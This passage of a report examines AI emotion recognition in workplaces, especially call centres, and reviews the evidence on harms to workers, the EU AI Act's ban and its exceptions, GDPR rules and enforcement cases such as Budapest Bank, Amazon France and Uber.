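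For *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) interviewed 33 people about storyboards of imagined systems. Participants included people who might help decide whether an organisation adopts wellbeing software and people who build AI, as well as workers whose data the software would use. Participants feared that managers or organisations would use wellbeing data for other purposes, even at the expense of workers' wellbeing. They also disagreed with the software's proxies for wellbeing, and with one another about what wellbeing means. For example, a parent might care most about leaving on time, but a system that looked for sociable messages would rate her poorly.

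Pannini and Benassi's British survey and the interviews by Dencik and colleagues both examine systems that call centres actually use. Pannini and Benassi also spoke to union representatives, who probably hear about scores only when workers complain, for example when an unexplained score costs someone a bonus. Both studies cover several forms of monitoring at once, so neither can isolate the effect of scoring tone or mood.

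People who imagine these systems may overestimate the harm, because they picture something more capable than employers can buy or underestimate how quickly they would get used to it. But they may also fail to foresee small, repeated strains, such as having to sound cheerful on the fortieth call of the day, so it is hard to say whether they overestimate the harm overall.

### Acting for the score

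Employers in service jobs expected staff to show particular feelings long before software could score those feelings. *Emotional labor*, an article in OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopaedia, describes how call-centre agents have to make customers feel comfortable and appreciated, whatever the agents feel themselves. Employers rarely write this rule down, but staff usually know it. The effort of following it is called emotional labour.

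A score turns the unwritten rule into a target for every call. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers may also perform feelings to hide their real ones from their employer. An agent going through a divorce, for example, might sound cheerful both to earn points and to avoid questions. The psychologist Tara Behrend warns that constant observation can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout, according to InternetUA. A worker who has to control her facial expressions for the software also has less attention left for the job.

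When people fake an emotion without changing how they feel, psychologists call it surface acting, and research generally links it to emotional exhaustion. Scoring therefore plausibly adds to exhaustion, particularly if pay depends on the result. It is unknown how much it adds in a job that already demanded a cheerful voice. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a Korean union survey of 168 call-centre workers in which 60.8 per cent thought conditions had worsened after AI arrived. But the survey asked about AI in general, which does much more in a call centre than score feelings.

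A clear standard might even reduce the strain if it replaced a supervisor whose expectations changed with her mood. But workers would have to know the standard, and agents who get scores without an explanation have to guess what it is.

### Paying for the software's mistakes

There is evidence that software often misreads feelings, and these errors matter most when an employer attaches consequences to the scores. A wrong score in a coaching session may waste half an hour. But British union representatives said a low score could cut variable pay by up to 40 per cent, so an agent who normally gets £250 a month in variable pay could lose £100.

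Suppliers can reply that errors average out when software scores every call. This is true of random errors. Suppose each call's score is typically off by 20 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An agent's average over 400 calls would typically be off by only 1 point (20/√400). If a supervisor made errors of the same size but listened to just four calls, the average would typically be off by 10 points (20/√4).

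But averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose the software takes 5 points off each of her calls because of her accent. Her average would settle around 67, however many calls it scored. If she needs 70 for a bonus, she would miss it almost every month. If the supervisor scored four calls instead, she would get the bonus in about 58 per cent of months, assuming he has no bias and his errors follow a bell curve.

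A supervisor who strongly dislikes her accent could treat her worse than the software does, but she might move to another team and find a fairer boss. One scoring system can apply the same bias to every agent in the company. The numbers are invented, but they show why an employer needs to check for persistent errors in particular people's scores as well as the system's average accuracy.

### Illness and unusual expression

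Depression can flatten a person's voice, and autistic people may use eye contact and intonation differently, so a system trained on other people could rate both groups as cold or disengaged. Participants in Corvite and colleagues' study feared that emotion recognition would increase bias and stigma, including against people with mental illness or a disability. *Data on Our Minds*, from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), also warns that emotion-tracking systems at work could discriminate directly or indirectly.

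Nobody has published error rates for workers with these conditions, so it is unknown how often this happens in workplaces. Inaccurate software might mark down an agent with depression for sounding unfriendly. She could also be harmed if the software were accurate, because it might lead her employer to suspect an illness she had chosen not to disclose. Corvite and colleagues similarly argue that some harms would persist even if developers solved the problems of accuracy and bias.

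Managers also notice when someone seems low, and some of them discriminate. Software is easier to hold to account in one respect, because an employer can calculate whether it scores one group lower than another. The employer could do this for age or sex with records it already has. But to test for bias against people with depression, it would have to know who has depression, and the workers the system could harm most might be the least willing to say. An outside researcher could instead test the software on volunteers without giving their diagnoses to the employer.

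An employer might argue that warmth is a genuine requirement of a job spent talking to upset customers. That may justify checking whether an agent listens and treats people decently, but it does not obviously justify penalising her for a flat voice if her customers get the help they need.

### Private feelings and the employer's power

Critics also object to emotion scoring on principle. They argue that an employer pays for someone's work and has no right to know what she feels while doing it. A worker who resents a decision can normally keep that to herself and still do her job well. In *Emotional AI and the future of wellbeing in the post-pandemic workplace*, Mantello and Ho (2023) criticize suppliers who present emotion recognition as a wellness tool, arguing that it extends management control to workers' feelings.

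Software that cannot read workers' feelings may still take away their freedom to relax at work. Workers rarely know how well a system works, so they may guard their faces and choose their words as if it could read their feelings. Their real feelings would remain private. If a camera confuses concentration with anger, the employer has learned nothing true about the worker's anger, which gives some reason to doubt claims that today's products expose people's inner lives.

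The shift in power depends even less on the score's accuracy. An employer can use a score to deny a bonus or justify a warning, while the worker has only her own word to dispute it. Kawakami and colleagues cite an interview study that found even progressive companies often treated employees' health mainly as a means to profit. Such an employer could find a wellbeing score most useful for identifying workers who are likely to become less productive.

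The agents Dencik and colleagues interviewed instead traced their problems to the business model and their managers. If they are right, a trustworthy employer could use the same software with little harm, and banning it would leave a bad employer many other ways to pressure staff. But managers change, and a new one may inherit years of scores that staff accepted under the old one. Workers who cannot afford to quit also have little choice about consenting to being scored.

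### What the tools could do for workers

The most humane reason to estimate workers' feelings is to help someone in distress before she collapses or resigns. *Using AI to predict service agent stress from emotion patterns* (2021) developed a measure of agents' stress from the emotions in real calls. A supervisor might find it hard to notice stress that builds up over a series of hostile calls, but an employer with such a measure could respond with a break or easier work. The measure helps only if the worker wants help and her employer offers it without holding the score against her.

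Workers may be reluctant to have their feelings scored. Constantinides and Quercia note that earlier research found acceptance was highest for tools meant to improve workplace safety and lowest for continuous, unobtrusive stress detection. Granger advises employers to earn trust by acting on survey feedback before collecting passive data. Staff may already have said in those surveys what is wrong, for instance that the evening shift is understaffed. An individual stress score would then add little, although it could still help someone who does not feel able to speak up.

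Protecting workers from abusive callers is a stronger reason to use the software, because it can analyse the customer without analysing or recording how the worker feels. It could alert a supervisor when a caller starts shouting or making threats, so the worker doesn't have to either put up with it or hang up. The supervisor could listen before intervening, which would limit the harm if the software had mistaken fear for aggression.

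Scores might also protect a worker from an unfair boss. If a supervisor who dislikes an agent picks out her two worst calls of the month, the agent could use a record of all 400 calls to show that those two were unusual. She would need access to the scores and the recordings, and a right to have someone reconsider a result she believes is wrong.

The best outcome evidence comes from *Half human, half machine*, a field study of 2,459 call-centre interactions. The researchers built emotion recognition software to help agents manage customers' emotions, and agents who had it were significantly more effective at this than a control group. The researchers also propose that succeeding at this can improve how agents themselves feel, which is plausible because a calmer customer is easier to talk to. An extra prompt during a difficult call could also distract agents, so the effect on them may depend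 on how the software presents its advice.

The software in that study helped agents deal with customers, which is very different from judging agents on their own feelings. No controlled field study appears to have tested whether scoring workers' emotions improves their wellbeing, their pay or the service they give. The existing evidence is therefore more favourable to software that helps agents with distressed customers than to software that reports agents' feelings to their managers.

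## What does the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it allow?

The AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, allows high-risk systems if their providers and deployers meet a set of duties, and places few requirements on most other software. Under the Act, a call centre may use software that tells an agent her customer is getting angry, but it is almost certainly breaking the law if the software analyses the agent's own voice and tells her manager that she is getting angry.

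The first proposal for the Act, in 2021, did not ban emotion recognition at work, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban was added later and has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days after it took effect, the European Commission explained how it interprets the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret the ban more narrowly or more broadly.

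### The ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, unless the system is for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so both the provider and the deployer can break the law. Having bought the system from someone else is no defence for an employer. The article makes no exception for workers who consent.

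The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. Its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs, exclude programs that only carry out rules people wrote. A trained emotion classifier clearly meets the definition, but a meter that flashes whenever a voice passes 80 decibels probably doesn't. The ban does not cover a supervisor who listens to a call and decides that the agent sounds bored.

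The scope of "infer emotions" is less clear. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system, for the Act as a whole, as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions. The ban mentions only inferring emotions, while Recital 44 also mentions identifying them. The European Commission reads the ban as covering both identifying and inferring, and both emotions and intentions. On that reading, the ban applies whether software matches a face to a pre-programmed emotion or uses machine learning to determine the emotion.

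The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, doubts in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the ban extends to intentions, since neither the article nor Recital 44 mentions them. It gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings and detects that she intends to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both hold that the ban covers intentions. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because software that predicts a resignation from someone's face would probably first infer that she is unhappy, and the ban does cover emotions.

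Recital 18 lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission treats the list as open and warns that calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects when a lorry driver is tired does not count as emotion recognition. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, gesture or tone, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the software infers an emotion from it.

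Under this rule, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile. A hotel could count its receptionists' smiles too, but it could not use software to infer from a missing smile that a receptionist was angry with the guests. Counting smiles would still pressure receptionists to act cheerful. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that software can mistake the effects of tiredness and pain on people's faces for emotions, and that the Act does not specify whether a mood counts as an emotion.

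The words "of a natural person" limit the ban to inferences about individuals. The European Commission accepts that a system may measure the general noise and mood in a crowded place without inferring what any particular person feels. But its list of prohibited systems includes one that monitors a team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from voices and images in video calls. So an employer probably can't avoid the ban by averaging the results for a department if the software first infers emotions from each person's face.

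The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, as any physical or virtual place where people do tasks assigned by an employer or another organisation, such as a shop, a building site, a car or a video call. Contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people count, so a courier who works through an app has the same protection as an office clerk. The ban also covers staff on probation, and it covers job applicants because they too have much less power than the employer. A company therefore may not use emotion recognition on recorded job interviews.

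### The biometric limit

The ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as covering only systems that use such data. The Commission bases this on the definition in Article 3(39) and argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. On this reading, the ban does not cover a system that infers emotions only from the content of written text, but it does cover one that infers them from how a person types, because the rhythm and pressure of keystrokes are behavioural biometric data.

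Suppose an employee types, "Fine, I'll do the late shift again." The European Commission interprets the Act as banning her employer from using AI to infer resentment from the pauses between her keystrokes, but not from her words, although her words are likely to reveal more.

Apart from this limit, the Commission interprets "biometric data" broadly, to include voice, posture, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the AI Act does not require that the data could identify the person. Data from a camera system that can classify a frown but cannot tell whose it is would therefore fall within the Act's definition.

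The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission has overlooked Recital 14, which requires the Act's notion of biometric data to be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. If a court applied the GDPR's definition in full, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban because they cannot identify anyone. A court could instead decide that the ban also covers systems that do not use biometric data, because Article 5(1)(f) does not exclude them. Suppliers that relied on the Commission's advice when selling text analysis would then have sold prohibited products.

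The case against the limit is that it depends on the type of signal rather than the harm. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by the weak science behind emotion recognition and partly by the imbalance of power at work. Both reasons still apply when software analyses a worker's messages instead of her face. The limit may also be easy to avoid. A call centre could transcribe its calls and have a language model infer the agents' feelings from the transcripts alone.

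One reply is that a ban on all emotional inference from text might even cover a program that sorts staff survey comments into complaints and praise, which few people would want to outlaw. Text analysis also remains subject to data protection law and, when an employer uses it to evaluate staff, to the Act's high-risk rules. These are fair reasons to treat survey software gently, but weaker reasons to let an employer score each named worker's resentment. Lawmakers could have distinguished the two uses by whether the software reports on individuals.

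Denmark has adopted the Commission's approach. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a summary by the country's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), says the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. It also says that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data, a reason for the ban that would apply equally to text.

### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. An employer could, for example, provide a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions.

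The medical exception does not cover general wellbeing. The Commission says that systems that detect burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited, as would emotion recognition that assesses motivation or job satisfaction. The ban therefore covers biometric tools meant to find workers in distress. This is a drawback if such a tool works and the employer really wants to help, although the employer can still offer confidential counselling to everybody without inferring who needs it.

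The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop could not rely on it to look for signs of guilt in its cashiers' faces after a theft. An employer generally may not use AI devices to measure workers' anxiety or boredom, but the Commission allows this if stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when people work with dangerous machines or chemicals. The employer may not then use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

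Critics can fairly say that employers could stretch this exception. Many ordinary jobs involve something dangerous, such as a forklift truck, a deep fryer or a delivery van, and the Commission does not say how serious the danger must be. The employer is also the first to judge whether its own case qualifies. In a joint opinion on the draft Act, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection authorities had instead suggested a general ban on emotion recognition, except for well-specified uses "for health or research purposes".

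The European Commission sets conditions that would rule out many weak safety claims. The employer must have an explicit need for the system, judged by the safety purpose and not by the employer's convenience. It must also consider whether something less intrusive would work as well, and limit the system to the people, places and times that require it. For example, an employer worried about distracted press operators would have to consider a guard that stops the press when a hand comes near, and could not justify reading the operators' faces if the guard works.

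Suggested safeguards include a written expert opinion on the particular use. EU employment law requires the employer to consult workers or their representatives. The Commission says an employer who skips this step cannot rely on the AI Act to introduce the system.

However narrowly it is drafted, the exception allows emotion recognition where a mistake could kill someone, even though Recital 44 describes the technology as having limited reliability. If the software reads a panicking crane operator as calm, her colleagues may trust the reading and fail to step in. It would make sense for the necessity test to include accuracy, since a system that does not work cannot be necessary for safety. The Commission suggests an expert opinion, which would be a step towards this, but does not require one.

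The Commission also accepts that a call centre may use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, if the results do not reach those responsible for human resources and cannot affect her assessment, promotion or anything else in the working relationship. NICE's suggestion that supervisors coach low-scoring agents would be hard to fit within these conditions if the scores came from the agents' voices, because a supervisor who coaches an agent usually has a say in her assessment too. A private practice tool that only the agent can see would fit much better. The article itself contains no exception for training, so an employer who relies on this one depends entirely on the Commission's interpretation.

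### Customers in front, staff in the background

The ban does not protect customers. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect a caller's anger or impatience, for example to help employees cope with angry callers, a use the European Commission mentions. A supermarket may use cameras to look for someone who seems about to commit a robbery, if it has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track its employees.

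Such systems often capture staff as well. Cameras used to detect aggression at a football stadium also record the security guards, and the Commission concedes that such a system cannot completely avoid inferring their emotions. The Commission places the system outside the ban because its main objective is not to assess employees. The deployer must still take steps to avoid screening staff and remains responsible for making sure that the system does not harm them.

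How easily an employer can exclude workers from the emotion analysis depends on the equipment. If a call centre records the agent and the customer on separate channels, it can send only the customer's channel to the emotion software. A camera behind a shop counter films both people, so the shop would have to filter out the cashier's face, perhaps by recognising her position or uniform. The guidelines contain no technical standard for such filters, and the Future of Privacy Forum complains that they deal with the problem only superficially.

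Even if the software perfectly separates callers' voices from agents', an employer could still use its findings against an agent. For example, the employer might cut her bonus whenever the software finds that her callers sound angry. The ban does not seem to apply here, because the employer has inferred nothing about her own emotions. The Act's rules on employment systems fit this case better.

The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products with emotion recognition as a side feature, such as meeting software that mainly transcribes but can also infer how the speakers feel. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban may cover a product on sale if it is capable of inferring emotions. The ban applies more clearly to an employer who switches the feature on for staff meetings, because it covers use as well as sale.

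Some critics think the law should not allow emotion recognition on a shop's customers while banning it on the staff. If software cannot reliably infer emotions from workers' faces, the same problem applies to customers. The data protection authorities' joint opinion called the use of AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" in any setting. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* that it has also called for bans on emotion recognition systems.

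Defenders can reply that an error matters more when the person reading the result controls your wages. A customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can go elsewhere, while a worker would have to leave her job. This unequal power justifies stricter rules for workplaces than for advertising billboards, but it does not justify more lenient rules for police questioning. People being questioned cannot walk away and may have more to lose than a worker, yet the Act allows police to use emotion recognition on them as a high-risk use.

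### What employers must do outside the ban

Emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban are generally high-risk, including tools that infer customers' emotions from their faces or voices and workplace tools that qualify for the medical or safety exception. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, also covers AI that employers use to recruit, to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and to monitor and evaluate performance. A system can therefore be high-risk without estimating any mental state. For example, AI that ranked warehouse workers by their scan times would probably qualify.

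The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also meet accuracy requirements, although the Act sets no minimum score. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the Act does not require their agreement.

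The employer must also assign human oversight to a suitable person. In a passage on police systems, the European Commission explains what Articles 14 and 26 require of this person. Both articles also apply to employers. The overseer needs the competence, training and authority to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. She should also be able to stop the system if it does not work as intended. A team leader who sees only "empathy: 44 per cent" and cannot change the score would fall well short of these requirements.

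None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for Annex III uses, including employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments did not delay the ban on workplace emotion recognition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

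| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| New bans on the sexual material described above | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including employment and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
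| High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people comes from Article 50 of the Act, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, stresses that the 16-month postponement does not affect it. A bank that analyses its callers' voices for anger must therefore already tell them, but a bank that uses AI to score its agents' transcripts for politeness has no duty under the AI Act to tell the agents until December 2027. Data protection or employment law may require it to tell them now.

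Two of the other changes could affect these products. The amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a supplier that needs to identify test speakers with disabilities to check whether its software scores them lower. The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute notes. That saves small suppliers money, but their customers may have less evidence about how a product works.

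The Act sets a minimum level of protection for workers. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, and encourage collective agreements that do the same. The European Commission suggests, for example, that a country could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Fines, and who imposes them

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a post by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two limits applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also impose much smaller fines.

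National authorities do most of the enforcing, and the think tank calls the system "highly fragmented and decentralized". Denmark, for example, divides enforcement of the bans among several bodies. According to the *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* from the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the agency enforces five of them, including the ban on inferring emotions at work, while the data protection authority enforces two others and the courts' administration also has a role. Orrick reports that the July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. A supplier that sells the same voice software in ten countries may still have to deal with ten authorities, which could disagree about whether a given use counts as training or assessment.

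As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public fines, findings of a breach or formal complaints under Article 5(1)(f). The closest case is in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante (2026), inspected the company Myndoor in June 2025 after press reports. Workers can choose to use Myndoor's plug-in, which analyses the sentiment of messages they send on Slack and Teams. Employers can buy the plug-in for their staff and ask for an aggregated report on users' stress levels, according to Mondaq's *Analysis of work-related stress using AI*.

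Italy's data protection authority closed its investigation into Myndoor on 14 May 2026 without establishing a violation on the facts at the time, but it issued a formal warning (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*). The warning concerns the reports to employers and cites both the GDPR and the AI Act (PPC Land, *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws*, 2026). The authority did not fine Myndoor.

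In *AI Act loophole*, the privacy commentator Robert Bateman suggests that the company got round the ban by offering the tool as an "employee perk". But the Commission reads the ban as excluding tools that analyse only the words of a message, whether or not they are perks. The case is therefore a poor test of how an authority would treat an employer who scored its workers' faces or voices.

In September 2026, Denmark's agency also announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a plausible place to look for voice scoring, but the agency also enforces four other bans, including one on manipulation, so inspecting that industry does not show that it was looking for emotion recognition.

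The lack of public cases could mean that employers and suppliers are obeying the ban, or that authorities have barely started to enforce it. Breaches are also hard for workers to notice. A call-centre agent may know that her employer records her calls, but she usually cannot tell whether the software bases her score on her words, which the Commission would allow, or on the sound of her voice.

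## What do Europe's data protection and employment rules add?

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers a worker's words as well as the sound of her voice, so it matters much less here that the AI Act's ban is limited to biometric data. Any information about an identifiable person is personal data, including an opinion or a wrong guess. If software labels an agent "disengaged", that label is her personal data, and she can normally ask for a copy. The GDPR requires the employer to justify such labels but doesn't forbid them outright, and regulators and courts decide case by case whether the justification is good enough.

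### What an employer has to justify

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. One of these is consent, but it rarely works for employers because it must be freely given, and a worker who fears for her bonus or her contract can't easily refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employers should rely on another basis for most uses of staff data. It allows exceptions, such as when a film crew is shooting in part of an office. Staff can validly agree to appear in the background if those who refuse can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere. An employer who wanted consent to score agents' voices would have to offer the same pay and shifts to those who refused and to those who later withdrew their consent.

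Many employers rely instead on their "legitimate interests". The employer needs a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the worker's own interests must not outweigh it. Reducing customer complaints is a legitimate interest. But if supervisors could find the same problems by listening to ten calls a month, scoring emotion in every call is hard to defend as necessary. Inaccurate scores weaken the employer's case further, because they do little for the employer's purpose and can still harm the worker.

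Health data gets extra protection, and so does biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. An employer may process either only under listed exceptions, for example to meet duties under employment law or for occupational medicine. The identification condition leaves a large gap, because analysing an agent's voice for boredom may fall outside the stricter rule even though a voiceprint that logs her in is covered. Emotions are not themselves a protected category.

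Some mood scores could still count as health data. A "burnout risk" score is a statement about health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. The limits of that ruling are unclear. A year of low-mood readings might well reveal depression, but one flat-sounding call probably reveals nothing about a worker's health.

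Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, as dismissal does. There are exceptions, including for decisions that a contract makes necessary, but a worker subject to such a decision must have safeguards, such as a person who can step in and a chance to contest the result. The article doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, so employers have an obvious reason to have someone sign off on what the software decides.

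The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an employer might not avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve bonus cuts straight from a list of empathy scores. This analogy is untested for emotion scores, and Article 22 does not protect a worker whose manager carefully considers a score that is wrong.

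Before starting anything likely to pose a high risk to people, the employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. In it, the employer describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures to reduce them. Under EU regulators' guidance, processing that shows any two of nine warning signs usually requires an assessment. Emotion scoring at work shows at least four: it evaluates people, monitors them systematically, uses new technology and affects people with little power to object. If the employer can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting. The weakness is that the employer writes the assessment itself and need not publish it.

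### The bank that analysed emotions in calls

Budapest Bank used AI software to pick out keywords and estimate emotions from the voice in recordings of its customer service calls. The bank used the results to choose which dissatisfied customers to ring back and to check the quality of its agents' work. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

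The bank had told callers that it recorded them, but not that software would analyse their voices. In its impact assessment, it had recognised that the processing was high-risk but offered no real way to reduce the risk. The bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working efficiently, but the authority found that the bank had never properly weighed these against the interests of the people on the calls. In the authority's view, only free and informed consent could justify analysing emotions in someone's voice.

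This is one of the few European fines for inferring a mental state rather than for recording behaviour. It mostly concerned customers, but the authority's reasoning would restrict employers more. If only free consent makes the analysis lawful, and employees can rarely consent freely, a call centre has almost no lawful way to score its agents' voices for emotion. But one national authority's reasoning doesn't bind the others. There appears to be no widely reported court ruling on the fine, so it is unclear whether the authority's view of consent has been tested on appeal.

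### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. The company runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. The case concerned only workers' behaviour. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needs some scanner data to run a warehouse, but objected to three measures. The first flagged an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The second recorded periods of scanner inactivity lasting ten minutes or more, and the third recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

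The CNIL reasoned that measuring pauses this closely could force workers to justify every short break. Amazon also kept detailed data and statistics on each worker for 31 days. The CNIL thought this excessive, because supervisors could already use live data to help someone in difficulty, and weekly totals were enough to plan work and assess people. It also found that Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers or adequately secured its video surveillance.

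Amazon argued that the measures served quality and safety, since a worker who scans too fast may not be checking the item. It called the CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal. The decision is best treated as the regulator's interpretation of the law, which the French courts can correct.

The CNIL objected to how much Amazon measured with the scanners and how long it kept the results. It didn't need to find that the scanners were inaccurate. On that reasoning, an employer couldn't justify an emotion score just by making it more accurate. It would also have to explain why it needed a record of every worker's mood at all.

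### Drivers who lost their accounts

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against Uber and a rival app, Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said its own specialists had reviewed these decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had spoken to the drivers or what qualified them to judge. It found that the reviewers' part in some of the dismissals was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

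Both companies also had to explain more of how their software worked. Ola, for instance, had to disclose information about its score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. That score is closer to an inferred mental state than a star rating is, because it is partly a guess about what a driver intends. The companies had argued that such details were trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold them altogether.

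The drivers had brought civil claims, so the appeal rulings imposed no fine. But in October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling on two dismissed drivers.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a far larger sum, €824,990,000. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently removed drivers whose reviews stayed low. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about these automated decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

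Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. The maximum was 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The GDPR does not prohibit scoring drivers or deactivating them, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber's mistake was to let software do both without human review. The same rule would apply to an employer who replaced customer reviews with a software score for friendliness, but the employer could comply and keep scoring by adding a competent human reviewer.

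### Couriers get a ban that office workers lack

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". It also bans processing data to infer such a state. The ban covers self-employed people as well as employees, and applies from the start of recruitment.

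This part of Article 7 isn't limited to biometric data. A delivery platform therefore can't use software to infer resentment from a courier's typing or from the words of her message. The Commission's reading of the AI Act would let an ordinary employer make that inference from the words. Article 7 also has no exception for medical or safety reasons, and it covers simple programs that fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

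The ban in Article 7 applies only to automated systems, so it does not cover a human dispatcher who notices that a courier sounds upset. It also leaves out nearly everyone in conventional employment. For example, it does not protect a call-centre agent on an ordinary contract with a bank, although she is much more likely than a courier to have software scoring her tone.

CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, a law firm's summary, lists further bans on processing private conversations and on collecting data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. The directive also bans using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union. Platforms must review the effects of their systems at least every two years. Staff who oversee the systems must have training and the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from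 dismissal for doing so. These requirements address the main complaint in the Amsterdam case, where Uber could not show that its reviewers had done much.

Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey is American and relies on workers' own accounts, but it suggests why human review matters before a worker loses income.

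#### Four countries out of 27

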